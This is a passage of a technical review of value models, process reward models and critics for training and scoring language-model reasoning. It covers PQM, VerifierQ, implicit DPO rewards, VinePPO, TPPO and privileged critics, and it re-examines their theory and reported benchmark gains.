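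Step 4 is missing a minus sign; the right-hand side should be −2x. The PQM score drops sharply at this step, while the classifier's score falls gradually and stays above 0.5 for two wrong steps.

At the end of the solution, PQM's score follows the correctness of the steps more closely than the chance of success. Step 6 incorrectly factors x² − 10x + 5 as (x − 5)(x − 1), which is the factorisation of x² − 6x + 5, the quadratic a correct solution would have reached. This mistake cancels the earlier one, so the model only has to test both roots in the original equation and reject 1. The model's chance of success has probably risen, but PQM's score falls again.

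The scores are not reliable log-odds either. Li and Li also show a solution to the same equation that is correct at every step and ends in 5. PQM scores its last step −1.41, which as log-odds would mean a 20% chance of success for an answer that is already correct. That score is still well above the lowest scores of the failed solutions, so a program that compares solutions by their lowest step score would choose correctly.

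### How much the ranking loss helps

For the main test, Li and Li trained the models on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels and had each one choose among 128 solutions to every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Policy | One solution | Outcome reward model | Classifier | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4% | 43.2% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |
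| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 38.2% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |

The gain of 11.6 percentage points over the classifier with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which the paper emphasises, is the most favourable comparison in the table. The classifier did worse as the number of solutions grew, falling from 43.6% with 8 solutions to 39.8% with 128. With 8 solutions, PQM led by only 4 points. PQM's 51.4% with 128 solutions also depends on setting ζ = 2, which did slightly worse than the classifier on the other two policies. With ζ = 4, PQM was ahead on all three policies, by 8.0, 2.6 and 2.0 points. On GSM-Plus, a set of school word problems, the gains with 128 solutions ranged from 1.2 to 4.3 points.

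PQM still needs a lot of labelled data. When Li and Li trained on half of the solutions, both PQM and the classifier did worse than a random pick from the 128 candidates, for all three policies.

The loss that follows the theorem most closely also ranks the wrong steps among themselves. With ζ = 4, it was 2.2 to 4.4 points less accurate than the simpler loss above. Li and Li blame the labels, because every step after the first error in Math-Shepherd's data is marked wrong without being checked. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses only the position of the first error, since what counts as correct may be ambiguous after that point. Li and Li also tried comparing the correct steps with only the first wrong step. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points for one policy and rose by 1.2 and 1.6 for the others, so the later labels add little. The margin matters more, since removing it lowered accuracy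 by 1.6 to 9.4 points.

### Problems with the ranking theory

Li and Li state that the advantage of a step is its Q-value minus the Q-value of the step before it. This requires the average Q-value of the possible next steps to equal the previous Q-value, which is true of probabilities but not of log-odds. In the counting problem, the chances of 0.9 and 0.2, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, average to 0.62, which has log-odds of 0.49. Averaging their log-odds with the same weights gives 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.76, which corresponds to a chance of 68%. The ranking theorem doesn't depend on this claim, because its proof uses probabilities and converting them to log-odds preserves their order.

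The theorem has a different gap because its proof treats all correct prefixes of the same length as equally promising. Suppose the policy takes a good correct step 70% of the time, a clumsy correct step 20% of the time and a wrong step 10% of the time, and then succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. Both of Li and Li's assumptions hold, and the chance of success before the step is 0.63 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.75. The clumsy step is correct but lowers that chance to 0.5, which the theorem rules out.

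The "optimal" policy is also a strong assumption. Under a truly optimal policy, a2 would be worth as much as a1, so the second assumption would fail. Li and Li tested their assumptions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct instead of an optimal policy, sampling 32 completions from each step of 256 solutions. The average success rate was generally above 50% after correct steps and below 15% after wrong ones, and it changed as predicted over the course of the solution. This supports the ranking as a tendency for that model, but doesn't show that it holds for every solution.

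Newer reasoning models are harder to handle because they often correct themselves in writing. When the policy notices the double counting in a2, its chance of success rises, but PQM's training labels mark the step where it notices the error as wrong. The published results provide little evidence about such models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 37.4% of MATH500 with one solution per problem, while the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that Kassenaar and colleagues used in 2026 solved 79.6% before they trained it further.

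Later papers have kept PQM as a standard comparison. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tests PQM's ranking loss alongside cross-entropy and squared error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tests PQM on ProcessBench, where a model has to locate the first error. To do this, it uses one part of the benchmark to choose a threshold for PQM's scores. The threshold is needed because PQM's loss sets the score of the bare problem to 0 whether the policy solves it 2% or 98% of the time and, when the labels are consistent, keeps rewarding wider gaps between scores. As a result, neither the zero point nor the size of a gap measures the chance of success.

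### The best next step as a target

Bootstrapping, as described earlier, uses the value of the step that the policy actually took next. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods in reinforcement learning, uses the best available next step instead:

target for Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over all next steps a′. With this target, a model can in principle combine the good parts of different solutions. If one solution begins well and ends badly, and another reaches a similar point and ends well, the first solution's early steps can still get a high value. This is attractive for offline training, which uses a fixed set of existing solutions.

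The maximum is easy to compute for single tokens because a network can score the whole vocabulary at once. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model finds paths through a graph, with one token per action, and its logits (raw scores for each possible token) serve as Q-values. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that value learning usually requires newly initialised output heads, and instead learns the Q-values through supervised fine-tuning.

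For sentences, the maximum is impossible to compute because there are too many possible texts. *VerifierQ* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2024) uses a substitute from implicit Q-learning. It trains a second network, V, on the Q-values of steps in the dataset, with a squared error weighted by τ when the Q-value is above V's output and by 1 − τ when it is below. The output that minimizes this error is called an expectile. It equals the average at τ = 0.5 and approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1.

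| τ | Value at s in the counting problem |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.852 |
| 0.99 | 0.895 |
| Maximum | 0.900 |

The maximum covers only the steps in the dataset. This makes the scores easier to compute and also more useful, because a maximum over all possible text couldn't distinguish a1 from a2.

Taking the maximum also favours steps that the network overrates. Suppose 20 candidate steps all have a true value of 0.5, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 predictions will average about 0.69, and the next update will pass this error back to earlier steps. Qi and colleagues found that changing one critical token to make a step wrong could raise its predicted value. To reduce the problem, they adapted conservative Q-learning, which lowers the predicted values of steps that the learned policy would choose and raises those of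 steps in the data. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such methods still can't go beyond what the dataset covers.

VerifierQ departs from ordinary Q-learning in another way that changes what its scores mean. It rewards each step with 1 if Math-Shepherd's label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The sum of these rewards could exceed 1, but the network's output can't, so Qi and colleagues halve the target:

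target for Q(s, a) = ½ [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

The paper proves that repeated updates converge to a single answer, but that answer is not the chance of success. The current step's label gets a weight of ½, the next about ¼, and the one after that about ⅛. With γ = 0.99, a label ten steps later gets a weight of 0.0004. The paper uses Q-learning to account for distant consequences, but this halving removes nearly all of their influence.

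In the experiments, a verifier with 1.1 billion parameters chose among up to 256 solutions. VerifierQ was more accurate than an ordinary process reward model on both GSM8K and MATH, but on MATH every verifier did worse than majority voting. Qi and colleagues used a different expectile setting for each test, the one that worked best there, which favours their method. Q-learning without the conservative term performed about as well as the ordinary process reward model, so taking the maximum helped little on its own.

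### Bellman targets for agents

Agents act in an environment such as a website, where some mistakes take many steps to undo. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, compute Bellman targets for them from trees of sampled attempts. A policy trained on expert examples explores each task, and the program then works back from the final rewards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′), over the next actions already explored

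A second network learns to predict these values by minimizing squared error, then scores the agent's candidate actions when the system is in use. Lin, Tang and colleagues reject online Q-learning, in which the agent would keep exploring as it learns, because the set of possible actions is unbounded and rewards are rare.

With γ = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, their target is the same as a hard label, so it tends to rise as the program explores more. The formula takes a maximum, although its description mentions an expectation over the policy's actions, which would not have this bias.

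To save computation, the program branches only in the first three to five steps of a task and stops expanding a branch that ends with a reward of zero. As a result, it may not retry a good action that was followed by one unlucky attempt. Lin, Tang and colleagues report better performance on three sets of agent tasks, including online shopping and simulated household work, and say that the method still performs well with almost half of the annotated data removed.

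### Q-values from the probabilities of a trained policy

Reinforcement learning uses Q-values to decide which steps a policy should make more likely. The calculation can also run in reverse. If a policy is known to be the best one for some objective, its probabilities reveal the Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues showed this for language models with an objective that combines reward with a penalty for change:

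expected reward − η × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

This is the penalised objective introduced earlier, and many papers write β in place of η. Let Q*(s, a) be the best value of this objective after step a. At prefix s, the policy has to choose the probabilities π(a | s) that maximise

Σ π(a | s) [Q*(s, a) − η ln(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

where π_ref is the reference policy. To solve this, define

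V*(s) = η ln Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a)/η)

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/η)

The definition of V* makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. Substituting both definitions turns the quantity to be maximised into V*(s) minus η times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the best policy and V*(s) is its value. Rearranging the definition of π* gives the main result:

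η ln(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities is therefore the advantage of the step. For ordinary text with no discounting and no intermediate rewards, Q*(s, a) = V*(s′), so the sum of the log-ratios over a partial solution telescopes to the Q-value of the latest step minus V*(s₀), the value of the problem before any steps.

With η = 0.1 and a reward of 1 or 0, V*(s) in the counting problem is 0.952, and the two steps have these values:

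| | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Chance of success under the reference policy | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| Q* | 0.989 | 0.839 |
| Probability under π* | 0.871 | 0.129 |
| η × log-ratio | +0.037 | −0.113 |

Neither Q* nor the log-ratio is a probability of success, but with a 0/1 reward the chance of success p under the reference policy can be calculated exactly from Q*:

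p = (exp(Q*/η) − 1) / (exp(1/η) − 1)

The two scores therefore always rank prefixes in the same order. With graded rewards, the order can differ, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of a safe branch and a risky one. A sum of log-ratios also lacks the constant V*(s₀), so we can use it to compare two attempts at the same problem but not attempts at different problems.

Rafailov and colleagues define Q* slightly differently, by including η ln π_ref(a | s) in it. The model's logits are then Q-values, and every language model, even an untrained one, is the best policy for some reward, though that reward may be meaningless. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged but changes all the Q-values, so the logits alone don't determine a useful score.

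Training has to connect the reward to something of interest, and direct preference optimization (DPO) connects it to preferences between two responses to the same prompt. DPO raises the summed log-ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the other. The unknown V*(s₀) is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

Rafailov and colleagues give evidence that DPO also learns which tokens matter. They planted a false salary and a false job title in a summary of a post about a job offer, and both errors stood out in the log-ratios, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. In a larger test, they searched for the most probable summary under a DPO-trained model, which in theory is a search for the highest value. Extending five candidates at once raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-chosen ones by 10% to 15%. With more than five, the summaries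 became extremely long and GPT-4 preferred them less often, a sign that the search had found text that the model overrates.

### Process rewards from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, extend the idea beyond DPO. They train a model π_θ so that its summed log-ratio over a complete solution predicts whether the solution is correct. The same sum over a partial solution then serves as its Q-value, with no labels for individual steps. If r(y) is the log-ratio score of a complete solution y, the score of a partial solution is exactly

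η ln E[exp(r(y)/η)]

averaged over the reference policy's completions. The proof is short. Exp(r(y)/η) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for y. Averaging the part of this ratio that comes after the prefix multiplies each continuation's ratio by its reference probability, which leaves the probabilities under π_θ, and these add up to 1. Only the ratio for the prefix remains.

This holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the partial scores agree with the model's own final scores, but not that the final scores are correct. Yuan, Li and colleagues also prove that the partial score lies between the average and the maximum of r(y), and argue that this should make it more accurate than soft or hard labels from rollouts. But a score isn't more accurate than two estimates just because it lies between them, and a soft label is correct on average for the policy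 that generated the rollouts.

One version of the method trains with cross-entropy and treats the sigmoid of r(y) as the probability that the solution is correct. Log-ratios can't represent such probabilities well. Because exp(r(y)/η) must average 1 over the reference policy's solutions, the average r(y) of the correct ones can't exceed η ln(1/p), where p is the share that are correct. With p = 0.62 and the experiments' η = 0.05, this limit is 0.024, and its sigmoid is 0.506, so a typical correct solution can't get a probability near 1 however good the training is.

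The method nevertheless takes little computation and is effective at choosing between solutions. Yuan, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, then had it choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three policies: the same model before this training, a larger Llama model and a Mistral model. On MATH500, the DPO version averaged 50.4% and the cross-entropy version 48.4%, compared with 47.8% for their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. That reimplementation took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results further.

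Two other results make it doubtful that the models had learned accurate Q-values. First, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 45.8% as a judge with no reward training, using only the probabilities it gave to each step. Since a single solution was correct 39.1% of the time on average, more than half of the DPO version's gain was available without reward training. Second, leaving out the reference model when scoring did no harm. Yuan, Li and colleagues note that the theory still holds with a uniform reference, but the average would then be over random strings of tokens rather than text a real policy would write.

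Training also made the models worse at solving problems themselves. DPO training lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 45.2% to 25.8%, and cross-entropy training lowered it to 28.6%. If the log-ratios were accurate for a 0/1 reward, π_θ would be the best policy for the penalised objective and would solve nearly every problem that the reference policy sometimes solves. The scores ranked other solutions well, but they must have been badly wrong about much of the text that the trained models tended to generate.

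*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one response changes the log-ratio score of another. The effect depends on which tokens the two responses contain, so two solutions with the same reasoning but different wording may not affect each other's scores in the same way. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) trains the model on the values of prefixes to address the mismatch between training on complete solutions and scoring partial ones. The resulting model generally chose between solutions at least as well as earlier models of this kind, though the paper describes locating errors as the more revealing test. To test Yuan, Li and colleagues' model on locating errors, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* had to use part of the benchmark to choose both a scoring rule and a threshold, much as others did for PQM.

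Training on pairs of individual steps is another way to improve the partial scores. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, 2024) use tree search to estimate the value of each action, then pair an action from the best branch with the lowest-valued alternative at the same point. They train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on these pairs using DPO, and use its log-ratio to rank the agent's candidate actions. The agent proposes only five actions at a time, so the method never has to compute a maximum over all possible text.

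On WebShop, a simulated online shop with rewards from 0 to 1, this raised a small agent's average reward from 0.30 to 0.61. Training on pairs of complete attempts raised it only to 0.50, so labels for individual steps helped here. Choosing the best of five complete attempts by their true reward also gave 0.50. On HotPotQA, which tests question answering with Wikipedia searches, the step-level model scored 0.35 and the best of five attempts scored 0.34, a difference of one question in a test of 100.

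On new tasks, the model agreed with the tree search about which of two actions was better only 83% of the time on WebShop and 67% on HotPotQA. The model also helped agents that had not produced its training data, but by less. GPT-4-turbo's average reward on WebShop rose from 0.58 to 0.64. Zhai and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the unfamiliar states and actions that other agents produce.

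## How accurately value models predict success

Researchers test a value model by comparing its predictions with the success rate of many rollouts from the same prefix. With 256 rollouts, the standard error of that rate is at most about 0.03, which is small enough for most purposes. With 16 rollouts it can reach 0.125, so some of the model's apparent error is measurement noise. Most of these tests concern critics, the value models that developers train alongside a policy.

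### Measures of accuracy

Squared error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the measured success rate. A model is well calibrated if its predictions match outcomes overall, so that about 70% of the solutions it scores at 0.7 end correctly. To test ranking, researchers sample several candidate next steps and record how often the model gives the best one the highest score. Sign accuracy is how often the model correctly predicts whether the chance of success rises or falls between two prefixes of the same solution, and random guessing would score 50%.

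A model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. In the counting problem, 62% of the solutions reach the correct answer, so a model that outputs 0.62 for every prefix is perfectly calibrated. But it gives the same score to a1 (subtracting the 16 multiples of 6) and a2 (adding 50 and 33 to get 83).

A model can also have a low squared error but poor sign accuracy, because problems differ greatly in difficulty while most single steps barely change the chance of success. For example, if a model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, its squared error is only 0.0025. When a step raises the chance of success by 0.28, as a1 does, the model will almost always predict a rise. When a step raises it by 0.02, the combined error in the two predictions is usually larger than the change, and the model will predict a rise only 61% of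 the time.

During training, developers often monitor explained variance, which needs no extra rollouts:

explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Here V is the model's prediction and R is the final reward. The score is 1 if the model predicts every outcome exactly and 0 if it does no better than a constant prediction. Even a perfect value model usually scores below 1, because outcomes are uncertain partway through a solution. After the first step of the counting problem, the true values of 0.9 and 0.2 explain only half of the variance in outcomes.

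### High explained variance, poor rankings

Explained variance can overstate a critic's accuracy, as an early test showed. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) trained policies of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH using PPO. The critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. *VinePPO* then measured the success rate after each reasoning step with 256 rollouts. On MATH, the share of predictions within 0.05 of the measured rate started low for the larger policy's critic and gradually rose to 65%. For most of the training run, that critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

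The critic's errors grew at later steps of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. Memorization could also account for the high explained variance, because the policy generated 64 solutions to every training problem over the run, which gave the critic many chances to learn which problems the policy usually solved.

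Most steps in their data changed the chance of success little or not at all, so some ranking errors would do no harm. VinePPO's own estimates identified the best step much more reliably, which shows that the task was possible. VinePPO has no critic and instead averages the results of nine rollouts from each step. The rollouts made each update up to twice as slow for the larger policy and five times as slow for the smaller one, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of PPO's time for the larger policy and one-third for the smaller. Singh and colleagues compared a similar method with GRPO instead of PPO and found that GRPO performed much better at an equal number of tokens.

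### Predictions that move the wrong way

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured sign accuracy, which is how often the critic's prediction and the success rate move in the same direction between neighbouring positions in a solution. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with PPO and tested the critic at five points, from update 100 to update 500. Each time, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of 64 training problems, and they estimated the success rate by running 128 rollouts from nine positions in every solution.

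The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first test and 45.91% at the last. In one solution, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the success rate by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

A systematic error could explain a sign accuracy below 50%, but noise in the rollouts couldn't, because it would only pull accuracy towards 50%. In many solutions, the chance of success probably rises slightly with each correct step and drops sharply at a mistake, so rises outnumber falls. A critic that lowered its prediction as the text got longer would then be wrong about the direction of change more often than right. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

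### Adding up changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic around a property of the true state value. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 or 0, V(s) is the probability that R = 1. If the policy adds step a, which leads to the new prefix s′, Bayes' rule gives

V(s′) = V(s) × P(a | s, R = 1) / π(a | s)

1 − V(s′) = (1 − V(s)) × P(a | s, R = 0) / π(a | s)

P(a | s, R = 1) is the share of successful rollouts from s that begin with a, and P(a | s, R = 0) is the same share among failed rollouts. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels π(a | s), and taking logarithms gives

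ln[V(s′) / (1 − V(s′))] = ln[V(s) / (1 − V(s))] + ln[P(a | s, R = 1) / P(a | s, R = 0)]

Each step therefore changes the log-odds of success by a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the step is in successes than in failures. The equation holds for a fixed policy if V(s) is strictly between 0 and 1 and both shares are positive.

In the counting problem, a1 begins 54 of every 62 successful rollouts (87.1%) and 6 of every 38 failed ones (15.8%). The ratio of these percentages is 5.52, and its natural logarithm is 1.71. Taking a1 raises the value from 0.62 to 0.9, so the log-odds rise from 0.49 to 2.20, also a change of 1.71. For a2, both calculations give −1.88.

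Changes in log-odds are not advantages, so TPPO converts log-odds back to probabilities before it calculates advantages.

A standard critic predicts the value of each prefix separately. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds it to the sum of all the earlier outputs and applies a sigmoid to the total. If each step were a single token, outputs of 0.49, 1.71 and 1.28 would give predictions of 0.62, 0.90 and 0.97, the values along the solution through a1. The only training label is still the final outcome. Every output affects all later predictions, so the gradient for output i adds up all of their errors:

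(1/T) × Σ (Vₜ − R), over all positions t from i to T

The log-odds equation doesn't by itself explain why this design should work better, because any sequence of predictions between 0 and 1, including a standard critic's, can be written as a running sum of log-odds changes. A more likely benefit is that neighbouring predictions differ by only one small output, so they fluctuate less. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the outputs after the first token had a mean of −0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.002. If thirty tokens in a row had outputs one standard deviation below the mean, a prediction of 0.5 would fall only to about 0.48. Outputs this small can track a gradual change but not a sudden drop like the one caused by the false claim about x.

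### A small gain in accuracy and a large gain in scores

With the policy fixed, the cumulative critic had a sign accuracy of 52.7%, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. On changes larger than one standard error, the accuracies were 53.9% and 51.1%. But the trained policies differed much more. Across seven mathematics tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6% with TPPO and 34.6% with PPO, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% with TPPO and 37.5% with PPO.

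Wang and colleagues suggest that better advantages connect the two results. They calculated reference advantages from the rollouts and found that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's in the last four tests. But this is a weak test of the critic. With λ = 1, the advantage is R − V, which is positive after every success and negative after every failure if V is between 0 and 1. If the critic's outputs stay in that range, the sign of its advantage can differ from the reference only where the reference is exactly zero, which happens when all 128 rollouts end the same way as the original solution.

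Such prefixes were probably more common under PPO because its policy had become more predictable. Evidence for this comes from the paper's counts of intervals in which the success rate changed at all.

| Policy update | Intervals with a change, PPO | Intervals with a change, TPPO | Difference | Gain in advantage sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5% | 69.4% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 58.7% | 72.5% | 13.8 | 15.3 |
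| 300 | 53.4% | 68.2% | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 47.5% | 67.3% | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 48.6% | 67.6% | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so almost all of the gain probably comes from the difference between the policies.

A more plausible link is that TPPO's predictions were closer to the true values overall. On AIME problems, their average error was lower than PPO's at every position tested. Lower error makes advantages less noisy, even if the critic often gets the direction of small changes wrong. TPPO's policy updates were also smaller, and its policy's output stayed more varied. The choice of loss mattered too, because a standard critic improved when it used cross-entropy instead of squared error, though not as much as with the full method. The cumulative critic did badly with squared error.

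### Critics that reason before they score

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that standard critics have a more basic limitation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a critic that outputs a number immediately after reading a prefix can do only a fixed number of computations in sequence. Theorists have shown that such networks can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which most believe is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. An earlier theoretical paper constructs decision processes whose values are as hard to compute as any problem in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, a standard critic can't represent those values, however it is trained. A critic that first writes out its reasoning can do more computations in sequence, and with enough text it can solve any problem in P.

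This proves that hard cases exist, but ordinary mathematics problems may not be among them. The result concerns optimal values, while a critic predicts the current policy's values, and approximate predictions may be good enough for training. In theory, the amount of reasoning also has to grow with the problem, but Shan and colleagues limit their critic to 1,024 tokens, a gap they acknowledge.

The researchers also tested the idea by training standard critics to predict the success of one fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. The critics had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and each size was trained with ten random seeds. The standard critics' average error was similar at every size and varied sharply between seeds. Critics that reasoned before predicting had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as the models grew.

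Shen and colleagues have some evidence that standard critics improve with size. Their 397-billion-parameter critic had a lower and steadier training loss than their 35-billion-parameter one. But the larger critic trained on 1.85 million solutions and the smaller one on 1.13 million, so size may not be the cause.

Shan and colleagues' critic receives the problem, the partial solution and instructions to judge the difficulty, infer the policy's ability from its writing, look for progress and errors, and give a score from 0 to 10. The prompt also states the policy's size and recent average success rate. The critic is first trained to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (R − v)², where v is its score divided by 10. The score can't reflect a rise from 0.91 to 0.94, because both round to 9 out of 10.

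| Critic | Squared error with information about the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5, untrained for this task | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning as well | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The untrained Qwen model did worse than a critic that always answered 5 out of 10, whose error would be at most 0.25. GPT-5, a far more capable model, also predicted poorly. It would presumably detect the double counting after a2, but it has no information about how often this policy repairs the error. Giving GPT-5 the policy's size and average success rate reduced its error by about a fifth, but its error was still 2.5 times that of the trained critic. The true success rates are estimated from only 16 rollouts per prefix, which adds at most 0.016 to every error in the table.

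The trained critic also ranked candidates better, picking the best of eight segments 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for a standard critic and 12.5% for chance. On AIME 2024 problems, which differed from its training data, its squared error was less than half the standard critic's (0.025 against 0.052).

The effect on the policy was smaller. After 200 training steps, the policy trained with the new critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, which uses a standard critic, and 50.2% for GRPO. Shan and colleagues later ran the two baselines with two more seeds each. VC-PPO's average rose to 50.9%, with a best run of 51.2%, and GRPO's fell to 50.0%. The new critic had only one run, so its lead over VC-PPO could be partly luck.

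Shan and colleagues estimate that achieving that lead took 2.1 times as much computation per update as PPO, and 4.5 times as much as GRPO over the whole run. They calculate that scoring 10 segments per solution instead of 33 would reduce the computation per update from 3.8 to 2.4 times that of GRPO, but they didn't test how this affects accuracy. They estimate that VinePPO, with four rollouts per segment, takes nearly eight times as much computation as GRPO.

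### Critics that see the answer

Giving the critic information that the policy doesn't have also makes the critic's task easier. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calls such a critic a privileged value function. A critic that is given the correct answer to the counting problem, 67, can recognise 83 as wrong without doing any arithmetic.

The policy can't learn to depend on this information, because the critic affects training only through the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. A baseline b that doesn't depend on the next token adds nothing to the average update:

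b × Σ π(a | s) ∇ln π(a | s) = b × ∇Σ π(a | s) = b × ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and the sum is zero because probabilities add up to 1. The critic may therefore take as input a reference answer, or other solutions to the same problem and their rewards, but it must not take the outcome of the solution it is scoring. If it did, it could predict R perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), which estimates values from the policy's internal states, meets the same condition by calculating the baseline for each solution from another, independent solution.

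Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models on three kinds of task, using a privileged critic that received extra information. It received the answer for a mixture of reasoning puzzles, the completed grid for Sudoku, and three other attempts with their rewards for CodeIO, where the policy predicts the inputs or outputs of programs. The privileged critic explained more of the variance in rewards than an ordinary critic on every task, and the policies trained with it earned the highest rewards.

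The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn. An ordinary critic has to determine whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, which means solving much of the puzzle. With an ordinary critic, the policy did worse than with GRPO's group average on Sudoku and slightly worse on CodeIO, but better on the reasoning puzzles.

To protect against a poor critic, Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which mixes the two baselines:

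baseline = (1 − ρ) × (average reward of the other solutions) + ρ × (critic's prediction)

The weight ρ starts at 0, and the program adjusts it to the value that would have best predicted the rewards in earlier batches. TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on the puzzles and formal proofs, matched it on CodeIO and fell short of it on Sudoku. Yet ρ ended highest on Sudoku. The researchers suggest that the critic eventually became useful there, but that a policy that relied on it from the start never recovered from the early damage.

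### When a critic pays for itself

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, work out how accurate a critic has to be to reduce the noise in the advantages. If its errors are unrelated to the true values and to the remaining chance in the outcome, the variance of the advantages is

- with a critic: variance due to chance + variance of the critic's errors
- with the group average: variance due to chance + variance of the true values

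The critic is therefore the better baseline if its errors vary less than the true values do, that is, if its explained variance is positive. After the first step of the counting problem, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.34, so a critic with typical errors of 0.3 would help. On a problem where every prefix's value is between 0.90 and 0.96, typical errors of 0.05 would be too large.

Pan and colleagues calculate explained variance separately for each problem. If it were calculated across many problems, a critic could score well just by predicting which ones are hard, and GRPO's group average already provides that information. Their method, EVPO, uses the critic on problems where its explained variance is positive and the group average on the rest.

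The table compares training without a critic, with an ordinary critic and with an improved method. All the models with fewer than 35 billion parameters are Qwen models.

| Source | Task and model size | No critic | Ordinary critic | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | competition mathematics, 7 billion | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.6% |
| Pan and colleagues | Sokoban, a puzzle game, 3 billion | 15.6% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
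| Pan and colleagues | WebShop, 3 billion | 14.3% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | mathematics, 8 billion | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Shan and colleagues | mathematics, 8 billion | 50.0% | 50.9% | 51.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | seven reasoning tests, 35 billion, several solutions per problem | 76.4% | – | 80.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | the same tests, one solution per problem | 70.4% | – | 80.9% |

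An ordinary critic is hard to justify for mathematics when the policy writes several solutions to each problem. In all three comparisons it finished within about a point of GRPO, despite using more computation. But in Pan and colleagues' tasks with many turns, it roughly doubled GRPO's success rate. Sudoku also has many turns, yet the ordinary critic lost there. Venkatraman and colleagues gave it only 20 updates before the policy began to learn, so it may have been too inaccurate early on.

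The best evidence that a critic can be worth training comes from training with one solution per problem. This avoids waiting for the slowest solution in a group, but leaves no group average to use as a baseline. Methods without a critic then often use the average reward of the whole batch, which ignores differences in difficulty. Suppose a policy succeeds on half of its attempts overall but only 10% of its attempts at one hard problem. A failure on that problem gets an advantage of −0.5 with the batch average but only −0.1 with an accurate critic.

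In Shen and colleagues' experiments with the 35-billion-parameter model, both methods without a critic improved at first and then got worse. More training would probably not have helped them, so S3AC's 10.5-point lead is unlikely to be due only to extra computation. S3AC was less successful with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, scoring 29.8% compared with 30.4% for one of the methods without a critic.

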